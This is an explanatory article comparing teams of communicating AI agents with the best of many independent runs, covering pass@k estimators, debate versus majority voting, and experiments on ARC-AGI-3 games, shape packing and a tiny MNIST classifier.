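# Do Teams of Communicating AI Agents Beat the Best of Many Independent Runs?

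## What is compared and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through many steps, running commands, writing code and using the results to choose what to try next. All of this accumulates in its context, the text that the model reads before each new step. A user can run as many copies of an agent as the budget allows, and has to decide how they should work. Each copy can attempt the problem alone, with the user keeping the best result, or the copies can read one another's findings while they work. Sharing findings could spread discoveries and warnings about dead ends, but it could also spread mistakes, and reading takes time away from working. Which arrangement gives the better result for the same budget is an empirical question, and most of the experiments testing it with AI agents date from 2025 and 2026.

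### Independent runs, verifiers and votes

Runs are independent when agents receive the same task and see nothing of one another's work. A language model's output is partly random, so even identical agents can produce different results. Choosing the best result requires a verifier, which is a procedure that scores candidate solutions. Examples include a test suite for a program, a proof checker for a proof, and a timer for code that has to be fast. Best-of-n, also written best@k, is the result the verifier scores highest among n (or k) independent runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called this quantity score@k when it tested agents on machine-learning research tasks. When results are only right or wrong, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

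*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard. It tested Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, on 164 short programming problems, each with its own tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests on 70.2%. A version of Codex further trained on correct stand-alone functions went from 37.7% to 77.5%. The paper also tried choosing among this version's 100 samples without running any tests, by taking the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability. This method solved 44.5% of the problems, about a sixth of the gain that was possible when tests were used to identify a correct sample.

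When no verifier exists, the usual substitute is a majority vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this as self-consistency. The method samples several lines of reasoning from one model and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. For a vote to succeed, the right answer has to be the most common one, whereas best-of-n needs it to appear only once. Voting also works only when answers can match, as numbers and multiple-choice letters can, but long programs rarely do. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising across four orders of magnitude in sample count, while majority voting levelled off after several hundred samples.

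### What counts as communication

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) defines communication precisely enough to classify most systems. A thread is a chain of model calls in which each call receives as input only the task and the chain's own earlier output. A system communicates if at least one call reads the output of another thread. A single agent that thinks for a long time does not communicate under this definition, and neither do a hundred agents whose answers go into a vote, because counting votes takes no model call. Debate, in which models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, does count as communication. So does a system that generates five separate answers and uses a sixth call to read them all and write a final one. A system whose agents can read one another's notes counts as communicating even if an agent ignores them, because the definition depends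 on what the set-up allows.

The communicating teams in the agent experiments are mostly flat, meaning that peers share a log or forum and no one manages them or assigns roles. In an orchestrated team, one agent hands out the work and collects the results. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, start k identical agents at once, each with its own context and scratch directory, and give them a shared log that they can add to but not edit. Each agent claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that no peer has claimed. It then posts findings with reproducible evidence, and is instructed to adopt a peer's approach only after seeing a clearly better result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use a looser setup in which each agent decides whether to use a forum with three commands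 (post a note, list the titles, read a note).

A communicating team's score, team@k, is normally the best result that any of its k members achieves. Best@k is also a maximum over k agents, so when both sides have the same model and the same resources per agent, they differ only in whether the agents could communicate.

### Why a single run is the wrong yardstick

Many published comparisons have set a multi-agent system against one run of one model. The system usually makes several attempts, and the best of several attempts scores higher on average than a single attempt, even if the agents never communicate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) includes a short proof. Let F(x) be the probability that one attempt scores x or less. The probability that all N independent attempts score x or less is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. The best of N is therefore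 more likely than a single attempt to score above any such x, and its expected score is higher whenever scores vary at all. That paper treats the effect as a bias, because someone who reports only the best of several noisy measurements overstates the skill behind them. With a sound verifier, the better solution is real, but its higher score still isn't evidence that communication helped.

A re-analysis by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example of this mistake. It uses data from *Debate or Vote*, a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, covering 14 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five samples 74.7%. The five samples were the debaters' own opening answers, given before they read each other's, so the vote took strictly less compute than the debate. Discussion lowered the score by about three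 points compared with the vote, but comparing the debate only with a single run would make it look like a gain of four and a half points.

The same reversal can happen with agents that use tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Park and colleagues measured 52.5% for one agent and 60.7% for a communicating pair. Two independent agents reached 62.4% when a task counted as solved if either agent solved it. The trial was small (two runs of the pairs, four of the single agents), and the scoring was slightly uneven because the communicating pair worked towards one shared final state while the independent agents kept two. The gap of under two points is therefore only weak evidence that communicating did harm, but the pair's eight-point lead over a single agent is not evidence that it helped, since two independent agents gained at least as much.

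Even when attempts are counted correctly, other differences between the two sides can make a comparison unfair. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and found 266, while independent agents running the same model found 21. But the forum agents used about 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The forum agents could also search anywhere, while each independent agent had a fixed place to look within the projects' core code. About half of the 266 flaws were outside that core code. When Anthropic counted only the flaws inside it, the two groups seemed to have used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

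### Estimating the best of k runs

Researchers estimate best@k by collecting one pool of n independent runs, where n is larger than k, and calculating the expected best result of k runs drawn at random from it. Repeatedly launching k new runs and recording the best result each time would take many more runs and give noisy estimates.

For tasks that are right or wrong, suppose s of the n runs succeeded, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b things from a. There are C(n, k) possible handfuls, and C(n−s, k) of them contain only failures, so

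best@k = 1 − C(n−s, k) / C(n, k).

Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator and warned against computing 1 − (1−p)^k from the observed success rate p. The formula is correct for the true success rate, but wrong on average when applied to the observed one. For example, if an agent succeeds exactly half the time, two runs contain at least one success with probability 3/4. An experimenter who makes only two runs will observe a success rate of 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula then gives 0, 3/4 or 1, which averages 5/8, while their estimator gives 0, 1 or 1, which averages the correct 3/4.

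Park and colleagues applied the estimator to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid-world games that come without instructions. They ran 64 single agents on each game. In the game SB26, one of the 64 runs cleared every level. Five runs drawn at random from the 64 include that run with probability 5/64, so best@5 is 7.8%. Teams of five solved the game in 15% of 20 trials, about twice as often. The difference is fragile, since a second successful run among the 64 would have raised best@5 to 15.1% and erased it. In the game FT09, six of the 64 runs succeeded, which gives a best@5 of 39.9%, while all 20 teams of five succeeded.

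Many tasks instead have graded scores, such as how fast a program runs or how tightly a set of shapes fits into a box. The estimator is then the average, over every subset of k runs in the pool, of the best score in the subset. It can be computed without listing the subsets. With the scores in ascending order, the score in position i is the highest in C(i−1, k−1) subsets, because the other k−1 runs must all come from the i−1 runs below it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. For k = 2, there are ten pairs. The 9 is the higher score in four of them, the 7 in three, the 5 in two and the 4 in one, so the estimate is (36 + 21 + 10 + 4) / 10 = 7.1.

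| Runs to choose from | Subsets | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 9.0 |

The second run adds 1.7 points and the fifth only 0.4. Gains generally shrink like this as runs are added, so other ways of spending the money could do better. For bell-shaped scores, the gain over the average grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of runs. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the graded estimator and the right-or-wrong one give identical numbers if the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

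Both estimators are limited by the size of the pool. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) proved in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when k is larger than the pool, so estimating the result of 100 solo runs from 64 requires an assumption about the distribution of scores. Estimates are also unreliable when k is equal or close to the pool size. The last row of the table uses only one subset, so its value depends on a single run, the one that scored 9. Wang and colleagues had 10 or 11 team runs per task, so their figure for the best of ten teams is little more than the best score they observed.

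### From independent runs to one big team

So far the choice has been between k agents that communicate and k that do not. Wang and colleagues place both in a larger family. They divide a fixed budget of B agents, each working for the same length of time, into B/k teams of size k. Members of a team share a forum but cannot see the other teams, and the verifier keeps the best team's result. With 100 agents, k = 1 is ordinary best-of-100, and k = 100 is a single large team, with no selection between teams. Intermediate values of k give arrangements such as fifty pairs or ten teams of ten. The estimators stay the same, but treat each team as a single run. Counting agents is only one way to equalize budgets, and two arrangements with the same number of agents can differ considerably in tokens or money.

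Researchers hold three views on where in this family to spend money. One is to pool independent runs, because most of the apparent benefit of communication comes from extra samples, which is how Sajjadi Mohammadabadi interprets much of the published record. Park and colleagues argue that agents should communicate whenever they have enough time and can check their own progress, because one agent's breakthrough then becomes the starting point for all. Wang and colleagues favour many small separate teams, so that members learn from one another while the teams stay different enough for selection to be useful. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the sceptical evidence comes largely from exam-style questions that a vote can settle, while the favourable evidence comes largely from long tasks with a scorer that agents can consult as they work.

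The answer also matters to people who forecast the pace of AI research, because AI companies now hand part of that research to agents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. If agents eventually do all of it, the number of "researchers" could grow as fast as computing power and software efficiency allow. How much that growth would speed progress depends on how many can work usefully at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team adds no discovery if it only repeats the first team's. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by a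 constant proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks this implausible and argues that at any given time there is a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed progress, set partly by how well they can avoid duplicate work and learn from one another's results. Hardly anyone has studied how high that ceiling is. One experiment Trammell proposes is to give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which additional agents mostly repeat what others have done.

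## The case for pooling independent runs

If one run solves a task with probability p, at least one of n independent runs solves it with probability 1 − (1−p)^n. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty is of little use alone, but at least one of 50 runs succeeds 92% of the time, and a verifier can pick out the success. The agents need no protocol for sharing work and use none of their budget reading messages. If one agent adopts a tempting wrong idea, only its own run is affected, whereas in a communicating team the idea could spread to every agent.

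The formula applies to one task at a time, and p varies between tasks. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, but extra runs would add nothing. Putting an average success rate into the formula therefore overstates the gain from extra runs.

Without a verifier, pooling depends on a vote. On a question with two options, five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a right majority 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives more often. Shared errors limit the gain. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) uses a standard formula for this, in which n votes are equivalent to n / (1 + ρ(n−1)) independent ones if the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. At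 ρ = 0.2, nine votes are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than five. A debate among copies of one model starts from the same correlated answers, so this limit alone is no reason to prefer debate.

### Why messages might add nothing

Communication seems as though it should help, because each agent gets to read text it would not otherwise have seen. Information theory gives a reason to doubt this. Let Y be the correct answer and X the evidence that every agent has, such as an exam question. An agent writes a message M using X and some randomness unrelated to Y. The data processing inequality states that

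I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a reader who already has X, the message adds nothing: I(Y; M | X) = 0. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves the same for a whole conversation, with any number of agents and rounds. If the agents have no relevant evidence beyond what they share, the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the evidence plus the transcript equals the best accuracy from the evidence alone.

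Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a version of the proof that needs almost no mathematics. Someone who has the full evidence can copy any method for answering the question from the agents' messages, by generating the messages the agents would have sent and applying the method to them. The full evidence therefore allows an error rate at least as low as the messages do.

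Communication can add information when agents hold different evidence, and the benefit may appear only when they combine all of it. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing any two tosses leaves the chances at 50–50, but knowing all three gives the answer. In most debate experiments, by contrast, every agent receives the same prompt.

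Agreement among such agents is also weaker evidence than it looks, whether or not they talked to each other. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language model write up to 32 reports on the same evidence and combined them as if they were independent. The estimate's stated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range kept narrowing while the evidence stayed the same.

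The data processing inequality applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything the evidence implies, which real models do not do. The product of two large primes determines both of them, so in this sense a message that states the primes adds no information for someone who has the product, but it still saves that person a great deal of work. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) shows formally that for a reader with limited computing power, computation can create usable information, and the inequality no longer holds. Without this limit, the argument would also rule out any gain from votes and longer chains of reasoning, which start from X and add no information about Y, yet both raise accuracy.

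The argument also assumes that the agents get no new information from outside. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to debates in which each round builds only on the previous round's answers, and finds that information about the evidence can fall but never rise from round to round. This limit no longer holds if agents can go back to the evidence. For example, an agent that submits a program to a hidden test suite learns something its peers do not know, and can usefully tell them.

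So when agents all have the same closed question, any benefit of talking has to come from the extra computation involved. Only experiments can show whether reading peers' messages is a better use of that computation than sampling again or thinking for longer.

### Debate compared with voting

The 14 pairs of model and benchmark that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed come from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks. On average, the final vote over the five debaters' revised answers did worse than a vote over their opening answers, but the gap differed greatly between the maths benchmarks and the rest.

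| Average accuracy | Single run | Debate (two rounds) | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and school maths (4 pairs) | 78.9% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| Other five benchmarks (10 pairs) | 62.3% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| All 14 pairs | 67.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% |

Nearly all of voting's lead over debate comes from maths. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time before any discussion, 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. On the other benchmarks, which cover medicine, formal logic, common sense and people's preferences between chatbot replies, debate and voting tied, which still favours voting because it takes less compute. Longer debates lowered the overall average, from 71.5% after two rounds to 69.1% after five.

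Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. Suppose all five agents have a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that each is right with probability 0.6. Each agent hears five answers, including its own, and on average three of them are right. Its weights become 9 and 6 on average, so its expected probability of being right is 9/15, which is still 0.6. A particular debate can drift towards the right answer or away from it, but the expected probability stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a martingale. This result holds only if an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself, which is true of identical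 agents that all hear one another. A majority vote among the five agents raises the probability of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.68 without any discussion.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore the arguments behind them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. If good reasoning persuaded agents more often than bad, their accuracy would rise on average. The assumption looks reasonable for these two models, since the average accuracy of the five agents stayed roughly flat from round to round.

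Choi and colleagues also tried biasing debate towards correct answers. In one version, any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate, which requires an answer key. Five-round debates among Qwen agents then averaged 82.9%, against 76.9% for the vote. But the fair comparison is with five independent runs that use the same key, which would succeed whenever any one of them was right. Two practical versions used the majority's answer in place of the key and reached about 76% at best, which beat ordinary debate but not the vote.

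### Tests at equal budgets

The disagreement predates current models. Early work on debate compared three debaters with a vote over three samples, although each debater answers several times. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead compared debate and voting with the same total number of answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with a nine-answer debate and 88.2% with a vote over nine samples.

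*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 open models. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent samples from the same model. On four benchmarks of 100 questions each, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The vote beat debate by 2.3 points on commonsense questions, and the two were statistically indistinguishable on the other three benchmarks. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents reread one another's answers. Debate also took 1.6 times as long.

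Debate did help in these tests. Agents corrected wrong answers about twice as often as they abandoned right ones, and in a separate test of ten mixed-model teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through the fifth round. But voting was at least as accurate with the same number of answers. The two methods came close to a tie only after Ferreira and colleagues found and fixed a technical fault. Long debates had filled some models' context windows, leaving no room for a final answer, and the scorer counted the blanks as wrong. With that fault, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points in the comparison at matching sampling temperatures. Rerunning the affected cases with larger windows cut the gap to less than 0.1 points. Older reports of debate doing harm could contain the same error.

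Even when everything fits in an agent's window, reading other agents' messages can leave less room for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a fixed window for both. If the window is 4,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and each peer's message takes 400, an agent in a group of ten has only 200 tokens left for reasoning. Across 980 combinations of window and group size, covering five open models and four tasks, voting matched or beat debate 93% of the time, and debate was significantly better in 0.5% of cases. The gap was largest in small windows and almost disappeared in large ones, so much of debate's disadvantage here came from the space taken up by reading.

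Without communication, a token budget can go to one long run instead of many short ones. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent a budget of thinking tokens and compared it with five kinds of team that divided the same budget. The questions required several linked facts, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. At 1,000 tokens, averaged over four models and two benchmarks, the single agent scored 41.8%, the debate team scored 38.8%, and a group of independent workers with a judge model choosing among their answers scored 33.3%.

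Tran and Kiela's study is often cited as evidence against multi-agent systems, but with a budget of 1,000 tokens it is evidence against pooling too, because one longer run won. Dividing the tokens among several workers probably left each with too few to finish the chain of reasoning, and the judge was a model that could choose badly, not a verifier. With 10,000 tokens the results were almost the same. The single agent scored 42.6%, and debate and the independent workers each scored 42.0%. Teams did better relative to the single agent when Tran and Kiela damaged the text the agents worked from. When they replaced 70% of its tokens at random, a team that solved the problem in steps and passed messages forward beat the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

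*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which voting did not come out ahead. It compared methods by estimated computing time, using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. A single run scored 64.3%, the best vote 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several model calls propose answers, further calls read all of them and write improved ones, and a final call combines the results. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents was still gaining. I would not put much weight on debate's 1.3-point lead over voting, because it is about the size of the sampling error on either score and each method's figure is the best of several configurations tried on the same questions. The 2.7-point lead of mixture-of-agents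 over voting is harder to dismiss. On balance, published comparisons still favour pooling on questions of this kind, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies also found.

### Agents that revise alone

Agents in a debate read their peers' answers and also get another attempt at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effects of the two. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice before a vote. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the control, each agent received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer.

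On 1,017 school maths problems with unusually large numbers, a single pass by Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6%. Debate raised this to 58.8%, but control agents that revised alone reached 61.0% and used 5,396 tokens per problem, compared with 18,240 for debate. Agents that read reasoning about unrelated problems scored 63.2%, although some of that reasoning may have contained useful examples of arithmetic. Revising alone scored higher than debate with all three models on both benchmarks tested, though the differences for Llama were too small to be conclusive.

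The damage from debate varied greatly between models. On the maths problems, Ministral-3-8B agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers, while those with a wrong answer corrected it 10.7% of the time. For Qwen the rates were 6.9% and 18.8%. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, if agents correct wrong answers at a constant rate r and abandon right ones at a constant rate v, their average accuracy moves towards r / (r + v). That is 13% for Ministral and 73% for Qwen, so debate harms Ministral agents that start above 13% and helps Qwen agents that start below 73%. The martingale in *Debate or Vote* describes the case where gains and losses balance exactly, which evidently isn't true of every model. Qwen's agents did improve through debate, but they improved just as much without reading their peers, using less than a third of the tokens.

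One objection is that Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, so agents may have seen too little of an argument to judge it. Another is that an agent revising alone does not always improve its answers. In 2023 tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of self-correction.

Most of the models in these studies are also small or old by now, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) ran debates on 50 opinion questions among recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Agents ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no right answer, so these results don't measure accuracy. But if agents switch answers just as rarely on factual questions, debate would do less harm than it did to Ministral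 and would also have less chance to help.

### What short questions leave out

Defenders of communication can accept almost all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion, because the agents mostly faced short questions and could not check an answer before adopting it. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the lack of a verifier, without which agents give up better solutions for worse ones. The debate with an answer key is consistent with this, since accuracy rose sharply once agents stopped abandoning right answers. Ferreira and colleagues list code generation, where tests can check the work, among the areas they did not cover.

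Short questions also offer little partial progress to pass on. An agent halfway through a school maths problem has nothing to share that would save a peer much time, because the peer can work through the whole problem in a few hundred tokens. On long tasks, partial progress can be worth sharing. Suppose a task requires five discoveries in sequence, and an agent working alone makes each one with probability 0.3. A single run completes all five 0.24% of the time, and 100 independent runs include a success only 22% of the time. About 30 of those runs make the first discovery, while the other 70 fail at a step that 30 agents have already solved. The formula 1 − (1−p)^n is still correct for independent runs, but it treats p as fixed, and sharing a discovery that others can check could raise p for every agent. Wang and colleagues tested 12 long tasks with a verifier that could score every attempt,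 and ten teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of them.

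## The case for agents that communicate

Park and colleagues base their case for communication on tasks that take many steps. They argue that communication helps because agents can share verified progress, so once a score has confirmed one agent's improvement, all the others can continue from there.

A simple model shows what this could be worth. Suppose k agents face a task of m steps, and agent i would need a time X_ij for step j. If the agents work independently, the first success comes when the fastest agent has completed all m steps:

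T_best = min over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im).

If they share each step as soon as anyone completes it, the time is

T_team = (min over i of X_i1) + (min over i of X_i2) + … + (min over i of X_im).

For example, two agents might work on a task with two steps. The first agent would need one hour for step one and five for step two, while the second would need four hours and then two. Working alone, each would finish in six hours. If they share results, the first agent completes step one in an hour and the second then completes step two in two, so the team finishes in three hours. In this model, a team is never slower than the best independent agent, and its lead tends to grow with the number of steps.

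The model assumes that agents can share discoveries without overhead, that a verifier can confirm each step while they work, and that agents search afresh and independently after every handover. The last assumption is the easiest to break. If five agents split into two groups and everyone within a group tries the same thing, the team moves only as fast as two independent agents would. On a single-step task, the two formulas are identical, so sharing doesn't help. Park and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and don't claim that real agents follow it.

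### How the agents share their work

Every agent in a team receives the same prompt, which adds eight instructions to the ordinary task description. Each agent claims a numbered slot by creating a folder that only one agent can create, then writes down its approach and the assumptions it will deliberately avoid. If two agents choose the same approach, the one with the higher number has to choose another.

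After that, each agent repeatedly changes something, runs the task's scorer, and records the score and type of approach on a shared scoreboard. One shared file holds findings with the evidence for each, and another holds results that count against an idea. Agents must spend part of their effort trying to refute the leading idea or their own. Another file starts empty, and agents write their own rules in it when they overwrite or duplicate one another's work.

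An agent may adopt a peer's better result only after someone has reproduced it. It may also switch approach if its own is blocked or the run is about to end. When it switches, it keeps one real difference from the peer's approach, such as a parameter or a fallback, and records what it took and why. An agent whose best score has not risen for three attempts in a row must change to a structurally different approach that no active peer is using. No software enforces these rules, so agents can ignore them.

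### Games without instructions

Park and colleagues ran their main test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which an agent has to work out both the rules and the aim. Each game has several levels, and reaching the next one confirms that the last solution was right, so the task has a built-in verifier. Every agent played its own copy of the game and could take at most five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline.

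The experiment covered 25 games, with 64 solo runs and 20 runs of each team size per game. Teams of three solved 4.6% of games on average, against 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, against 2.2% for the best of five. Park and colleagues calculate that matching a team of three would take 13 independent agents, and matching a team of five would take 33.

All of the difference comes from four games. The averages and the results for three of these games imply the figures for the fourth.

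| Game | Solo successes in 64 runs | Best of five solo agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 15% |
| Fourth game (implied) | 1 | 7.8% | 20% |
| Other 21 games | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 25 | | 2.2% | 8.0% |

LP85 and FT09 account for about 87% of the teams' lead, and luck does not explain the result on those two games. No solo agent finished LP85 in 64 runs. Even if the true solo success rate were 4.6%, about the highest plausible rate after 64 failures, at least one of five independent agents would finish the game only 21% of the time. Teams of five finished it 65% of the time. The test is convincing evidence that communicating teams can do far better than independent agents on some games, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens, because no team or solo agent ever finished 21 of the 25 games.

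The estimate that it takes 33 independent agents to match the team of five is uncertain, because Sonnet finished a game only eight times in 1,600 solo runs. A random 33 of the 64 runs per game would solve FT09 99% of the time, and SB26 and the fourth game 52% of the time each. That brings their average up to the team's 8.0%, although they never solve LP85. Sonnet solved SB26 and the fourth game only once each. One more success on both would have lowered the estimate to 21 agents, and one fewer on either would have raised it to 64. Park and colleagues also suggest that the gains compound with scale, because the number of independent agents needed per team member rises from 4.3 for teams of three to 6.6 for teams of five, but two team sizes and eight solo successes are too few to establish that trend.

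Teams have a smaller advantage on the benchmark's official metric, relative human action efficiency, which gives partial credit. It scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions with a human's, and an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The best member of a team of five averaged 13.6%, compared with 8.8% for the best of five independent agents. The team's score was therefore about 1.5 times as high, while its solve rate was more than 3.5 times as high. The average team member scored 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents.

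That last comparison makes the teams look somewhat better than they are, because the metric counts only an agent's own actions. If an agent follows a route that a teammate found, its count leaves out the teammate's exploration. Copying also works better in these games than in most other settings. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the mechanics of the games are deterministic, so a recorded sequence of actions should work again for the next agent.

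Park and colleagues also tested whether a single agent could match a team of five if it had the whole team's allowance of actions. On LP85, the single agent peaked at 10%, while the teams were still at 90% on level five and finished the game in 65% of trials. On SB26, the single agent never finished. The teams' success on these games therefore did not come simply from having more actions. But Park and colleagues chose these two games because communication had helped there, so the test can't show that longer runs are worse in general.

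### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

The next task has no known best answer. Agents had to write a program that packs pieces made of one to ten squares into a rectangle of the smallest possible area. The program gets two seconds for each of 70 hidden cases, and its score is the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. Agents could submit programs as often as they liked and see the score each time. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) set the previous best score, 0.894, with four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared what they learned through a persistent memory.

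Park and colleagues report three pairs of scores, each the best run on its side.

| Model and time limit | Best solo run | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.883 (60 runs) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) |
| Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 0.893 (12 runs) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) |
| Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 0.891 (12 runs) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) |

The highest score, 0.945, surprisingly came from a three-hour run of the weaker model. Park and colleagues attribute this to the number of trials, since that score is the best of 20 teams and the other two team scores are each the best of two. They are probably right, and this means that results vary a good deal from team to team. The top row is the cleanest comparison, with 60 agents and three hours on each side. The hardware did not favour the teams, because three team members shared two processors, while each solo agent had two to itself.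 But the row compares the best of 20 teams with the best of 60 agents, so it doesn't show how a typical team of three compares with a typical best of three.

The log of the winning run shows how the agents built on each other's ideas. The first methods placed each piece as low as possible, and the score stalled near 0.80 because they left enclosed gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. One agent proposed choosing the position where a piece touches the most occupied squares. Its own version was slow, and the score hardly moved for about half an hour. A second agent then rebuilt the method from the first one's message, without reading its code, and raised the score to nearly 0.87. It then got past 0.90 by making the search fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third agent also counted contact with the walls of the box, and further refinements of that version reached 0.945.

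This is close to the relay in the model, except that the handover took work. The best solo agent also tried the contact rule but did not get the same results from it within three hours. Other teams considered searching every orientation but ran into the time limit. Much of the gain seems to have come from a second agent working hard on an idea that its inventor had not made practical.

The third task ran for 96 hours with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Agents had to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images, with at least 99.4% accuracy. The size includes the code and the learned parameters after compression. One team of four reached 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160. The smallest known human solution takes 2,461 bytes and is an open-source model that Park and colleagues retrained and compressed.

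The four team members started with four different designs. One of them then produced a 5,329-byte network that reuses a single set of filters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. The agents avoided the herding described in the model by improving different parts of the shared design. One found a way to shrink the final scoring layer, and another cut it further by restricting the stored numbers to five values. Late in the run, the agent that had started the shared design had a 1,993-byte version, while the best was 1,970 bytes. It combined its own changes with a teammate's scoring layer and took the lead at 1,959 bytes. The teammate then reordered some parameters to save two more bytes, which brought the final size to 1,957.

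With only one team and four solo agents, chance could account for much of the gap's size. But the gap is wide, and no solo agent beat the human solution. The winning program's accuracy is slightly less certain than its size. The agents could repeatedly check accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the winning program scored 99.41%, one image above the threshold. Chance moves a score on that many images by about 0.08 points either way, so the true accuracy could be a little under 99.4%. The solo agents could also use repeated checks to select their programs.

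### When independent runs do as well or better

Park and colleagues say that teams start slowly. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents led until each had written about 400,000 tokens. In the digit task, the solo agents were below 15,000 bytes while the team was still near 75,000, and the team took about an hour to catch up. A small budget can eliminate the team's advantage, because agents need enough budget to discover something before they have anything to share. When five agents had to share one agent's allowance of actions, no team got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26, and a single agent with the same total did better.

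Agents in a team also write more than agents working alone, so counting agents understates how much computation a team uses. Independent agents still needed 3.8 times as many output tokens to match a team of three and 4.9 times as many to match a team of five, which implies that a team of five wrote about 35% more than five independent agents. But those multiples depend on the same eight solo successes as the figure of 33 agents.

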